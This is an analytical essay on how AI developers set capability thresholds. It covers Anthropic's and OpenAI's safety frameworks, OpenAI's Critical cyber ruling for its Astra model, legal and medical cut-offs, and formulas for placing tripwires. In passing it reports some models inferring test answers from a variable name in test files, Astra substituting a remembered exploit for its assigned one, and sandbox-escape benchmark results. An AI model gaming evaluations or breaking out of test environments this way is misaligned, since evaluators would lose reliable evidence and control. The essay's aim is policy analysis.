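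Anthropic added safeguards despite the ambiguity, but the ambiguity weakened its attempts to persuade others. It had hoped that when a model reached a threshold, the evidence would help convince other companies and governments to act too. A company can commit to acting when it is unsure, but its uncertainty is a weak argument for making its rivals do the same.

### New lines for old

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 with two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic later labelled CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to produce and use known kinds of weapon with serious potential for catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it can significantly help stronger groups, such as moderately resourced teams with expert help, to produce novel weapons that could do far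 more damage than COVID-19.

In its 2026 system cards (the safety documents that accompany its models), Anthropic treats CB-1 as reached and CB-2 as not reached. For CB-1, it promises to keep at least the ASL-3 safeguards it already had, so treating that threshold as reached requires little more of it. For CB-2, its safeguards would have to cover more kinds of use. Anthropic also recommends that companies at CB-2 have security roughly at RAND's level SL4, which should stop most operations by leading state-backed groups. It does not promise to meet that level alone.

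CB-2 involves a more capable user and a far worse outcome than CB-1, so a steadily improving model would normally reach CB-1 first. The difference between the rulings therefore doesn't show a gap between two natural states.

Anthropic also cut its thresholds for AI research from two to one. Under version 2.2, if a model could fully replace an entry-level researcher, Anthropic would have had to explain in detail how it had reduced the risk from models with misaligned goals. Version 3.0 drops that end point and keeps only the higher threshold, which is an amount of acceleration, a doubling of the pace of AI progress. A model could now replace every entry-level researcher without crossing the remaining threshold, as long as the pace of progress had not doubled.

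Anthropic had already made a similar change in October 2024, when it turned its threshold for autonomous replication into a checkpoint that would prompt further testing. It explained that it had set the original level partly to have some threshold while it learned more about the threats, and that abilities at that level did not require ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic's policies never set a threshold for cybersecurity. Version 2.2 listed it as a capability to watch because Anthropic did not yet know where a threshold should go, and version 3.0 no longer mentions it. Just over six months after version 3.0 took effect, OpenAI declared that a model had reached the company's highest threshold for cybersecurity.

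### A single risk line

Holden Karnofsky, who had argued for if-then commitments before he joined Anthropic, led the work on version 3.0. He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single "risk line". Such a line would have to come early enough to keep companies from imposing significant risk, and late enough that a campaign for worldwide action could succeed. In his view, a company may lose the ability to show that the risk is low long before anyone can show that it is high. More than nine months after Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

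Karnofsky's argument is about evidence and politics, so it does not rule out a natural threshold. Even if there were a sharp threshold, a cautious company would act well before a model crossed it, and a sceptical government would wait until long after.

Karnofsky also says that under the old policy he felt enormous pressure to declare that models lacked the CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5 capabilities. A ruling that a model had reached either threshold would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down unilaterally, because it saw no other way to meet the security standard in time. He does not think that Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. His admission is more convincing than his defence of a policy he helped to write, because companies rarely volunteer that their safety rulings were under this kind of pressure.

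The pressure was possible because inconclusive tests leave staff some freedom in deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the burdensome consequences of a "yes" give them a reason to prefer "no".

### Did the ambiguity suit Anthropic?

A less charitable explanation is that the ambiguity suited Anthropic because it wanted to loosen its commitments. In version 3.0 of its policy, the company dropped its promise to pause if safeguards were not ready. It did so before any model had been found to reach the levels that might have required a pause, when its leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching them within two years. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, reports complaints that Anthropic had let its promise look more binding than it was. An escape clause in the old policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards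 if competitors went ahead without similar ones.

SaferAI had already found that several companies' commitments seemed to have weakened over time without clear justification. When a company changes a threshold and also judges whether its models have reached it, outsiders struggle to tell whether the company changed it because of something it learned or because it was retreating from its commitment.

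But ambiguity had made Anthropic stricter in 2025, because the old rule required it to act when in doubt. Anthropic also kept the safeguards it had added. Its main argument for dropping the pause was that if it stopped while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace. Clear test results would not make that argument stronger or weaker. The zone of ambiguity therefore helps to explain why the thresholds failed to persuade other people, but it can't justify dropping the pause.

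Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably. They think that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. But they also think that honesty about what a company will do is better than a promise it won't keep, and they value the regular risk reports that version 3.0 introduced. They point out that under the old policy, Anthropic began with demanding safeguards and could relax them if competitors did not match them. It now begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

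### OpenAI's High and Critical designations

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the associated risks before it releases a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI acted before it had proof that a model could do what the threshold described. It treated models as High in both biology and cybersecurity as a precaution. It announced stronger safeguards in June 2025, as its models approached High in biology, and first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026.

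On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level for cyber capabilities. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began to monitor everything the model did as an agent. On 18 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework and that the new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead.

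On 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company declared that Astra had reached Critical. OpenAI had used the same definition on both dates, so the ruling did not depend on a change of wording. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human intervention.
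- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI had gone from "cannot rule out" to a firm ruling in 25 days, while Anthropic was still uncertain about biology after nine months.

### What settled it

Standard tests could not have settled the question. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks, even at the lowest effort setting. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the model may have remembered some of the answers. In one task, Astra failed to exploit its assigned flaw, recalled a different published flaw and used that one. OpenAI therefore built a version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

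The strongest evidence came from tests on real, widely used software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and ordinary research tools, and let it run up to 64 helper agents. They watched for safety but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a browser that let it run commands on the computer underneath. The experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, and it succeeded in another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control of a well-defended operating system in 12 hours.

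These results are persuasive because the threshold describes something the model does by itself, so a model that breaks into a browser without help has demonstrated the capability. Testing a threshold for helping novices requires comparing groups of people, and the researchers can't let anyone complete the real task. This difference between the thresholds probably explains more of the contrast between 25 days and nine months than any difference between the two companies does.

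The ruling still required judgement about what counted as "many" and "hardened". OpenAI's experts describe attacks on one browser and one operating system. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra could exploit unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI does not explain how this fits with its results. Irregular may have used a stricter meaning of "hardened", or OpenAI's long runs with many helper agents may have let Astra do more. Irregular's tests alone would not have shown that Astra met a threshold requiring success against what Irregular calls fully hardened targets.

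The results also don't show a break between the High and Critical levels. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, did worse than Astra on the same tests but scored above zero on most of them.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol (High) | GPT-6 Astra (Critical) |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber: attacks on real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| The seven hardest FrontierCyber challenges | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
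| CyScenarioBench: long attacks, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Sandbox Bench: breaking out of test environments | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| SRE-Bench: working out how a program functions, within four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |

The odds of success rose about 3.5-fold on FrontierCyber, 4-fold on CyScenarioBench and 17-fold on Sandbox Bench, so the size of the increase depends on the test. We can't tell from two models whether the underlying ability jumped or rose steeply but continuously.

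OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after the ruling, with its most advanced cyber abilities restricted. A "yes" had meant several weeks of delay and the use of a good deal of computing power, but it did not force an indefinite halt. OpenAI was therefore under less pressure to say "no" than Karnofsky describes at Anthropic, where a "yes" on the higher thresholds seemed to require such a halt.

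### Thresholds on a smooth scale

OpenAI does not appear to have declared another model or capability Critical by the start of December 2026. It has instead proposed a different kind of threshold. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, the company suggests that the industry agree on successive capability thresholds and require proof of adequate safeguards before anyone passes each one. It would base them mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

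perplexity = e^(average loss per token).

Perplexity, for which lower is better, falls smoothly as models improve. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI's proposal builds on a 22 November essay by Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, who wanted developers to agree on what monitoring improvements they must make before each threshold. OpenAI has not suggested that anything special happens at a particular perplexity, so these thresholds would openly be cut points on a continuum.

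Perplexity limits would also be hard for companies to share. According to press reports on OpenAI's proposal, Pachocki accepts that perplexity is difficult to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Comparison is difficult partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 2,000, but the first divides it into 1,000 tokens and the second into 1,250. Their average losses per token are 2.0 and 1.6, so their perplexities are 7.4 and 5.0. A limit triggered by perplexity below 6 would catch only the second model, even though both predict the passage equally well. Outsiders also can't check the values that OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

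Within one company, though, staff could measure perplexity precisely and would rarely be unsure whether a model had passed a given value.

### No threshold, or tests too weak to find one?

Anthropic may be uncertain because there is no natural threshold, or because the tests are too weak to locate one. Anthropic favours the second explanation, writing that the science of evaluation is not yet developed enough to give decisive answers.

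Uncertainty about whether a model has crossed a threshold doesn't by itself show whether the capability has a natural threshold or lies on a continuum, because that is a separate question from how clearly the capability can be tested. Autonomous replication has a natural threshold at a reproduction number of 1, but no safe test can show which side of it a model is on. Companies can measure perplexity closely, even though it has no known natural threshold for danger.

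There is good evidence that the tests are weak. OpenAI used two interim tests to judge whether models had reached its Critical threshold in biology, and retired both in 2026. In one, a model had to pick out the proteins that would bind to a target. The models were not supposed to know that only one of the five candidates in each question was right, but some versions worked this out from a variable name in the test's files. In the other, a model designed DNA sequences and a computer program predicted how well they would work, so a high score might have meant only that the model had learned the program's mistakes.

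The same tests also support the view that OpenAI chose where to draw the lines. It set the passing marks at 30% for the protein test and 90% for the DNA test after surveying 20 experts and consulting its own experts. For a newer test on how viruses evolve, it surveyed 14 experts and acknowledged that setting a level was difficult. OpenAI suggested that a "qualitative capability shift" was most likely to appear at a high success rate on the DNA test. Such a shift would be a difference in kind, but OpenAI presented it as a hypothesis and did not identify what would change at 90%. Astra scored about 11%, so its result doesn't show whether a shift occurs at higher scores.

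For thresholds based on help to novices, the lack of a natural threshold explains better than weak tests why "significantly" is so hard to apply. Weak tests explain why Anthropic doesn't have a number for how much a model helps novices. But even a perfect trial would produce only that number, and somebody would still have to decide whether it was enough.

A cheap experiment could separate doubt about the test results from doubt about where the threshold lies. Researchers could give biosecurity experts invented trial results, stated as certain, and ask which ones amount to significant help. If the experts disagreed, better tests would not end the dispute, because it would be about where to draw the line. If they agreed on a level, they would still need to explain what changes at that level, since they might simply share a convention.

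For cyberattacks, researchers could look for a natural threshold more directly by repeating the browser test on older models and on versions of Astra saved during training, and recording how long each took to build a working attack. If earlier versions needed 60 or 120 hours where Astra needed 29, the difference would be one of degree. If every earlier version stopped at the same step however long it ran, and the next version got past it, that step would be a candidate for a natural threshold. Researchers could then give an earlier version the missing step. If it completed the rest of the attack, the ability to do that step would explain the difference between the versions.

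The equivalent experiment in biology would need a new group of novices for every version of the model, so companies will probably have to judge many more models against their thresholds before anyone can plot that curve.

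## Is a line on a smooth scale illegitimate?

Many thresholds in safety policies are cut points, and critics can object that nothing special happens at them. Suppose a policy requires strict safeguards for any model that gives a novice at least a 10% chance of making a biological weapon. A model that gives a 9.9% chance can go on sale at once, while one that gives 10.1% has to wait months for better security. The two models are almost equally dangerous, so treating them this differently seems unjustified.

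### The paradox of the heap

The objection resembles the sorites paradox, which philosophers usually credit to Eubulides, who lived in the 4th century BC. The name comes from the Greek word for a heap, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997). One grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one. Repeating that step enough times leads to the conclusion that a million grains don't make a heap. By the same reasoning, removing grains one at a time from a heap of a million leads to the conclusion that a single grain is a heap.

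The same argument works for AI models. Suppose the first of 101 models gives a novice no chance of making a weapon, and each later model adds half a percentage point, so that the last gives a 50% chance. If half a point never justifies stricter safeguards, the last model needs no more protection than the first. The same reasoning, run from the last model down, implies that the first needs as much protection as the last. Both conclusions are absurd, so something must be wrong with the reasoning.

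The objection is right that no single step matters much, but a hundred small differences add up to a large one. A policy without any line would treat the first and last models alike, which is a much worse mistake than treating two nearly identical models differently.

### Three accounts of vagueness

Most philosophers who study vagueness think the heap argument contains an error, but they disagree about where it is. Their answers have different implications for a tripwire.

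Timothy Williamson and others hold that vague words have sharp boundaries whose location nobody can know. On this view, one of the 101 models is the first "dangerous" one. That boundary would depend on how people use the word "dangerous" rather than on any change in the models or the biology, so it would not be a natural threshold. Williamson adds that inexact knowledge requires a margin for error. If we can judge danger only to within three percentage points, we can know that a model is safe only if a model three points more capable would also be safe. A tripwire should therefore come before the suspected boundary.

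Supervaluationists think the meaning of a vague word allows several boundaries. Suppose every reasonable way of making "dangerous" precise puts the line somewhere between a 5% and a 20% chance of success. A model at 2% is then definitely not dangerous, one at 30% definitely is, and one at 12% is neither definitely dangerous nor definitely not. If models are ordered by their chance of success, it is true that one of them is the first dangerous model, because this holds wherever the line goes, but it is not true of any particular model that it is the first. A company can put its tripwire at 8% or 15% without misusing the word, but not at 40%. A problem for this view is that the limits of 5% and 20% are also vague.

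Other philosophers hold that truth comes in degrees. "This model is dangerous" might be 0% true of the first model, 50% true of the middle one and 100% true of the last. Each step in the argument is then 99% true, which is why it seems harmless, but the 1% losses add up to 100% over a hundred steps. This account supports safeguards that tighten gradually. A company can gradually reduce the number of customers who get access or increase the share of conversations that staff review, but it must either publish a model's weights or withhold them. Critics also ask what could justify the exact degrees of truth that the account requires.

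### Two meanings of "arbitrary"

People call a line arbitrary if someone chose it for no reason, or if reasons narrowed the choice to a range and someone had to pick a point within it. A threshold that a company picked at random would be arbitrary in the first sense. A motorway speed limit is arbitrary only in the second, since there are good reasons against 30 km/h and 300 km/h but none that settle the choice between 129 and 130.

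The U.S. Supreme Court split over this distinction in *Louisville Gas v. Coleman* in 1928. Kentucky taxed the recording of mortgages at 20 cents per $100, but only if the loan ran for five years or more. On a $10,000 loan, the tax was $20 at 60 months and nothing at 59. The majority struck the tax down as arbitrary. In dissent, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the law must separate night from day and childhood from maturity, although logic cannot fix the exact point. He would have accepted the legislature's choice unless it was "very wide of any reasonable mark".

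Justice Louis Brandeis, also dissenting, listed dozens of similar lines that the Court had upheld. One fire inspection law applied to hotels with 50 rooms but not to those with 49. Under an Illinois inheritance tax, someone who inherited $10,000 paid 3% and kept $9,700. Someone who inherited $10,001 paid 4% on the whole sum and kept $9,600.96, which was $99.04 less.

Holmes had the better argument about where to put the line, but the majority objected to charging one borrower the full tax and a nearly identical borrower nothing. It accepted that Kentucky could charge more for longer loans. A tax proportional to time would have been $19.67 at 59 months and $20 at 60, and nobody would have cared about the exact boundary. A line can therefore be in a reasonable place and still have consequences that are too abrupt.

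In *Line Drawing in the Dark*, Kolber (2021) calls a law "smooth" if a gradual change in what people do leads to a gradual change in how the law treats them, and "bumpy" if a small change sometimes makes a dramatic difference and sometimes none. In a smooth law, a misplaced line causes only a small error. Many American courts used to deny an injured person any compensation if they were even slightly at fault. Most now reduce the payment in proportion to the fault, so a small misjudgement about blame no longer deprives the victim of all compensation.

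Kolber is more worried about lines that people draw "in the dark", without knowing their purpose or consequences. If a hundred women lined up by height, you couldn't sensibly mark where "tall" begins without knowing whether the point was to reach a shelf or to play professional basketball. Jurors face this problem when the choice between manslaughter and murder depends on whether a driver's recklessness was "extreme", and they usually don't know what sentence each verdict carries. Evaluators who have to decide whether a model helps novices "significantly" are in a similar position if nobody has told them how much harm the policy is meant to prevent.

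Kolber suggests telling jurors about the sentences, because the line's meaning depends on its consequences. This could backfire in AI companies. Karnofsky knew the consequences of ruling that a model had crossed a threshold, so he felt pressure to rule that it hadn't. A company could avoid this problem by having the people who set the line weigh the consequences, and having people with no stake in the result judge whether a model has crossed it.

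### Why fix a line at all?

A company could avoid drawing lines by promising "reasonable precautions" and judging each model individually. Lawyers call such a requirement a standard, as opposed to a rule such as a numerical speed limit. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by when officials work out what is required, which is before people act for a rule and afterwards for a standard.

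Rules usually take more work to write but less to apply. Suppose a rule takes experts 100 hours to write and 2 hours to apply to each model, while a standard takes 10 hours to write and 20 to apply. The total time is the same for five models, and the rule takes less for six or more. A rule also lets developers predict the result before they spend money on training. But it will also catch some harmless cases and miss some harmful ones, mistakes that a judge who looked at each case could avoid.

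How much effort a fixed line saves depends on what it measures. A limit on training compute is easy to apply because developers already know roughly how many operations they use. Applying a limit of "10% of novices succeed" could require a laboratory trial as slow and expensive as the 2025 trial with novices, even though the limit looks equally precise. Companies also release only a few frontier models a year, so saving effort is a weaker argument for fixed lines in AI than it is on the roads.

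A line also helps people coordinate. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York without being able to communicate. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Many other places and times would have worked as well, but these were conspicuous, so people expected others to choose them too. Competing AI companies have a similar problem when each would accept a delay only if its rivals did the same. If they agree to pause at "significant" danger, each can interpret the word to suit itself, whereas a numerical threshold lets each see when another has broken the agreement, provided that outsiders can check the measurement.

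Round numbers and differences in kind both make good coordination points. Schelling observed that "no gas" was an easier limit for both sides to keep in wartime than "some gas", because any partial limit would have led to arguments about how much gas to allow and where. A natural threshold in AI capabilities could help in the same way, but only if everyone could see it.

Fixed lines also limit motivated judgement. In a version of the heap puzzle that philosophers call the forced march, a person has to classify the items in a long series one by one. If every item looks like the last, the person feels bound to give the same answer each time. A company that compares each model only with its predecessor is in the same position. Its staff can truthfully report "no significant change" every time while the total change becomes very large. A line fixed in advance makes them compare every model with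 the same point.

### A limit without a safe dose

For decades, radiation regulators have relied on a line they chose on a scale they treat as smooth. Some injuries do have a threshold. According to a UK government document on radiation protection, doctors do not expect direct tissue damage below an absorbed dose of about 100 milligray. But for cancer, regulators use the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that risk rises in proportion to dose, with no safe level.

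Researchers cannot easily test that assumption at low doses. About 40% of Americans develop cancer at some point, according to Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026), so a small dose would add very little to an already high risk. AI evaluators have a similar problem when they look for a small increase in novices' success in a small trial.

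The public limit is nevertheless set at exactly 1 millisievert (mSv) a year above natural background, excluding medical treatment. For the kinds of radiation that most often expose the whole body, that is about a hundredth of the dose at which tissue damage becomes a concern. By a common estimate, each sievert (1,000 mSv) adds 5 percentage points to a person's risk of fatal cancer. The table shows the added risk from one year's dose under that estimate.

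| Dose in one year | Added lifetime risk of fatal cancer | Position relative to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 mSv | 1 in 200,000 | Well below the public limit |
| 0.9 mSv | 1 in 22,000 | Just below the public limit |
| 1 mSv | 1 in 20,000 | Public limit |
| 1.1 mSv | 1 in 18,000 | Just above the public limit |
| 50 mSv | 1 in 400 | US limit for workers |

Nothing special happens at 1 mSv. Nor does the curve show why American radiation workers are allowed 50 times as much as the public, since the same dose does roughly the same damage to both. The difference reflects a judgement about who should bear the risk. Workers know about it, are trained and paid, and can leave the job, while people who live near a plant may have had no say.

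The limit can also be one rule among several. ICRP (2007), the recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection, combines dose limits with two other principles. Justification means that any use of radiation should do more good than harm. Optimisation means that operators should keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), taking economic and social factors into account. A plant that exposes its neighbours to 0.9 mSv has met the limit, but if it could cheaply reduce the dose to 0.1 mSv, it must do so. This answers much of the complaint about near-identical cases, because operators on both sides of 1 mSv have a duty to reduce the danger.

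In July 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed dropping ALARA and relying on its dose limits. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) reports that the commission also considered declaring a dose below which radiation counts as safe, but decided that the evidence did not support one and kept the linear model. The NRC wanted clearer lines, and the president had ordered it to consider them, but it still did not claim that its limits marked a natural threshold.

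### What a cut-off throws away

Doctors also base decisions on cut-offs in continuous measurements, such as blood pressure. Large studies have found that in middle age, the risk of dying of heart disease roughly doubles with every 20-point increase in systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading). With a cut-off at 140, a patient at 141 counts as having high blood pressure and a patient at 139 doesn't, although their risks differ by only about 7%. A patient at 181 gets the same label as the one at 141 but has about four times the risk.

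In 2017, American cardiologists lowered their definition of high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80, which raised the share of US adults with the condition from about 32% to 46%. European cardiologists kept the higher figure. Both groups knew that risk rises with pressure, but they disagreed about the pressure at which the label was useful. For many of the newly labelled patients, the American guidelines recommended drugs only if their overall risk was high, so the cut-off alone did not decide treatment.

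Altman and Royston (2006) explain in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables* that splitting patients into two groups at the median of a continuous measurement reduces a study's power to detect a relationship by as much as discarding a third of the data. In a study of patients with a liver disease, a statistical model that used the exact level of bilirubin, a substance in the blood, explained 31% more of the variation than one that used only "high" and "low".

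If a measurement follows a bell curve and has a straight-line relationship with the outcome, splitting it at the median preserves 2/π, or about 64%, of the information. Three groups of equal size preserve about 79%, four about 86% and five about 90%. By the same reasoning, a policy with several capability levels preserves more information than one with a single tripwire, and publishing the test score as well as the level preserves all of it.

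These losses count against using cut-offs to analyse data, but not against using them to make decisions. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, a guide for cancer researchers, makes this distinction. A doctor eventually has to prescribe a drug or not, and a company has to release a model or not. Both should keep the exact measurement until they have to decide, and only then apply the cut-off.

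Cut-offs can even be the better tool when data are scarce. *Cumulative Frameworks as a Pragmatic Alternative to Multivariable Modeling*, which concerns a coronary care unit, argues that when bad outcomes are rare, there may be too few to estimate a reliable curve, and thresholds that doctors choose in advance may be more stable. AI catastrophes are an extreme case, since there are no past examples to estimate a curve from.

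### The EU's compute line

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and it openly treats that line as a convention. A developer that used 1.01 × 10²⁵ operations has to notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. One that used 0.99 × 10²⁵ normally doesn't, although the two models might be indistinguishable in use.

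The law allows for mistakes in both directions. A developer above the line can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the line as posing it. The Commission can also change the number as technology improves. The line therefore determines whether the developer or the Commission has to start the argument, but the outcome can still depend on evidence about the particular model. This makes the law less "bumpy", in Kolber's sense, than it would be with the number alone.

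California's 2025 law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times as many. If 10²⁵ marked a natural threshold for danger, one of the two legislatures would have made a large error. Both numbers can be reasonable as conventions, because the laws impose different duties and a legislature may want to cover more or fewer companies.

### Gaming, drift and false reassurance

Even if a line is in a reasonable place, people may exploit it. If the line is 10²⁵ training operations, a developer could stop at 0.99 × 10²⁵ and improve the model in ways the count leaves out, such as letting it reason longer when it answers. Staff could also try less hard to elicit a model's capabilities in testing, so that it scores just below a threshold.

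Staying just under a line isn't always gaming, though. A driver who slows from 150 km/h to 129 because the limit is 130 is driving more safely, which is the purpose of the limit. If a company weakened a model so that it helped novices less, that would also reduce the danger. Gaming happens when the measurement falls but the danger doesn't, so the remedy is to measure something closer to the harm, use several measurements, or let a regulator act on cases below the line, as the EU does. A vague standard would not remove the temptation to game the rule, because a company could exploit the wording instead.

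Lines can also drift under pressure. If a company raised a 10% limit by one percentage point a year, each change would look trivial, but after seven years the limit would be 17%. This is the heap argument applied to the line instead of the models. Better algorithms can also change what a line covers while its number stays the same. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, matching a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today will take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ in two years, well below the EU's line.

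Some changes to a threshold are justified, as when doctors learn that a lower blood pressure is worth treating. Altman and Royston warn researchers never to try several cut points and keep the one that gives the most convincing result, because this will exaggerate the difference between the groups. Similarly, to guard against unjustified changes, a company should not choose or revise a threshold after seeing which side its new model falls on. It should compare each revision with both the original threshold and the latest one, so that small changes can't accumulate unnoticed. Writing the threshold down as a number makes this comparison possible, but doesn't ensure that anyone will object to a change.

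False reassurance is harder to deal with. People may treat everything below a line as safe, although the last model below it is almost as dangerous as the first one above. Radiation protection addresses this with ALARA, the duty to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable even when they are under the limit. The dispute over the NRC's proposal to remove ALARA shows the drawbacks of such a duty. The commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, compared it to a rule that drivers who already obey a limit of 55 miles per hour must also drive as slowly as is reasonably achievable, which might mean 50, 45 or 25. According to the National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026), the commission believes that ALARA has led to inconsistent enforcement and to spending with no meaningful gain in safety.

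Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists replies that without ALARA, companies would lose an incentive to keep up the practices that protect workers and the public. KIRO 7's *As Trump boosts nuclear power* reports that the NRC expects doses to stay far below the limits anyway, partly because work in areas with more radiation is slower and more expensive. AI companies have no equally clear reason to stay far below a capability threshold, since a more capable model is usually worth more. They therefore need a duty that applies below the line more than nuclear plants do. To avoid the vagueness Nieh complains of, a policy could require particular steps, such as more frequent tests, at stated distances from the threshold.

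### Would a natural threshold be legitimate by itself?

If researchers found a natural threshold, it would answer the complaint about near-identical cases, since behaviour on the two sides would differ in kind. But that wouldn't mean anyone should act there. For example, small language models' scores changed abruptly when they learned to answer multiple-choice questions in the right format, but nobody would want a law that took effect at that point. Radiation limits show that a line can be worth having even where no natural threshold exists.

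Even if a dangerous capability has a natural threshold, people still have to decide how much risk to accept. In autonomous replication, for example, a population of copies can grow only if its reproduction number is above 1. Suppose evaluators estimate that number at 0.8 for a new model, with a standard error of 0.15. If the errors follow a bell curve, there is about a 9% chance that the true value is above 1. A company that tolerates a 10% chance would release the model, but a regulator that tolerates 1% would not allow it. More research into where the threshold lies would not settle their disagreement, because they already agree about the threshold and the evidence.

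Whoever chooses between 10% and 1% also needs the right to make that choice. A company gets most of the profit from a release, while the public bears much of the risk if copies spread. Locating the threshold is a scientific task, but completing it doesn't give a scientist the authority to accept a risk on other people's behalf. The gap between the radiation limits for workers and for the public reflects the same concern about consent.

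### What makes a chosen line legitimate

A cut point can be legitimate if it meets several conditions, and a natural threshold would have to meet most of them too.

- **It measures something connected to the harm.** The connection can be loose if the measurement is cheap and the line only triggers a closer look, as with training compute. It has to be much stronger if crossing the line leads to a ban.
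- **Its authors give reasons for the range and admit that they chose the point.** They should state what harm they want to prevent and why a much higher or lower line would be wrong. They don't have to prove that 10% is better than 9.9%.
- **They fix it before they know the results.** Anyone who wants to change it later should publish the reasons and show how far it has moved from the original.
- **The consequences are no more abrupt than they need to be.** Where safeguards can tighten in stages, they should. Where they can't, a developer or regulator should be able to challenge the result for a particular model.
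- **Duties continue below the line.** A company that is just under a threshold should still take cheap precautions and disclose how close it is.
- **The people who bear the risk have a say.** A company can set a line for risks that fall on itself. If the harm could reach millions of people who never agreed to it, a public authority that answers to them should set the line or at least approve it, and someone independent of the company should check which side a model is on.

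## Where should a tripwire go?

A tripwire has to go off before a model becomes dangerous, because safeguards take time to build and developers test their models only at intervals. Developers therefore have to set it by working back from the point of danger, whether that point is a natural threshold or a level of risk that people have agreed not to exceed.

### Working back from the danger

Suppose a model becomes dangerous when its 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, reaches 40 hours. Horizons double every four months, the safeguard takes eight months to build, and the developer tests its models every three months. In the worst case, a model crosses the line the day after a test. The developer finds out three months later and needs another eight months to finish the safeguard. Ability grows for 11 months in the meantime, which is 2.75 doublings, so the line has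 to be at

40 × 2^(−11/4) ≈ 6 hours.

Tests also understate a model's ability if evaluators don't get the best out of it. If they measure only half of the true horizon, a model that can really do six-hour tasks scores three hours, so the line on the test has to be at three. In general,

line = D × e × 2^(−(L + G)/T),

where D is the point of danger, e is the share of the true horizon that tests reveal, L is the lead time, G is the gap between tests and T is the doubling time.

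The table keeps the danger at 40 hours and the tests three months apart, and assumes that they measure ability correctly.

| Lead time of the safeguard | Horizons double every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 16 hours | 20 hours | 27 hours |
| 8 months | 3 hours | 6 hours | 13 hours |
| 12 months | 1¼ hours | 3 hours | 9 hours |
| 24 months | 5 minutes | 22 minutes | 3 hours |

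Each safeguard needs its own tripwire because lead times differ so much. A filter that takes a month to install can wait until models can do 20-hour tasks. Work on a safeguard that takes two years should have started when models could do 22-minute tasks. Models passed that point long ago, so a developer who still wants the safeguard should start now. The highest levels of computer security may be in this position, since RAND judged in 2024 that some of the work might take years.

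A developer willing to stop improving its models can set the line much later. If it halts as soon as a test shows that a model has crossed the line, it has to allow only for progress during the three months between tests, and the line moves from 6 hours to 24. So a company that drops its promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, needs earlier lines to get the same protection. Even during a halt, though, users may find better ways to use a model already on sale.

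METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are behind the leading ones, deals with this by requiring new tests at least every six months. It also requires testing any model trained with four times the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) of the last one tested. With six months between tests instead of three, the line in the example falls from 6 hours to 3.5.

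### If the danger jumps at an unknown point

The calculation so far assumes that the developer knows where the danger begins. If the danger instead begins suddenly, at a level of ability that nobody knows, safeguards may come too early and deny people some of the benefits of AI, or come too late to prevent harm.

Let a be the cost of each doubling by which the safeguards come too early, and b the cost of each doubling by which they come too late. Let F(x) be the probability that the jump lies at or below ability x. Now consider letting models become slightly more capable before the safeguards start. If the jump is still ahead, this saves a per doubling. If models have already passed it, it costs b per doubling. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the expected saving, a(1 − F(x)), is larger than the expected cost, bF(x). The best place for the safeguards to start is where the two are equal:

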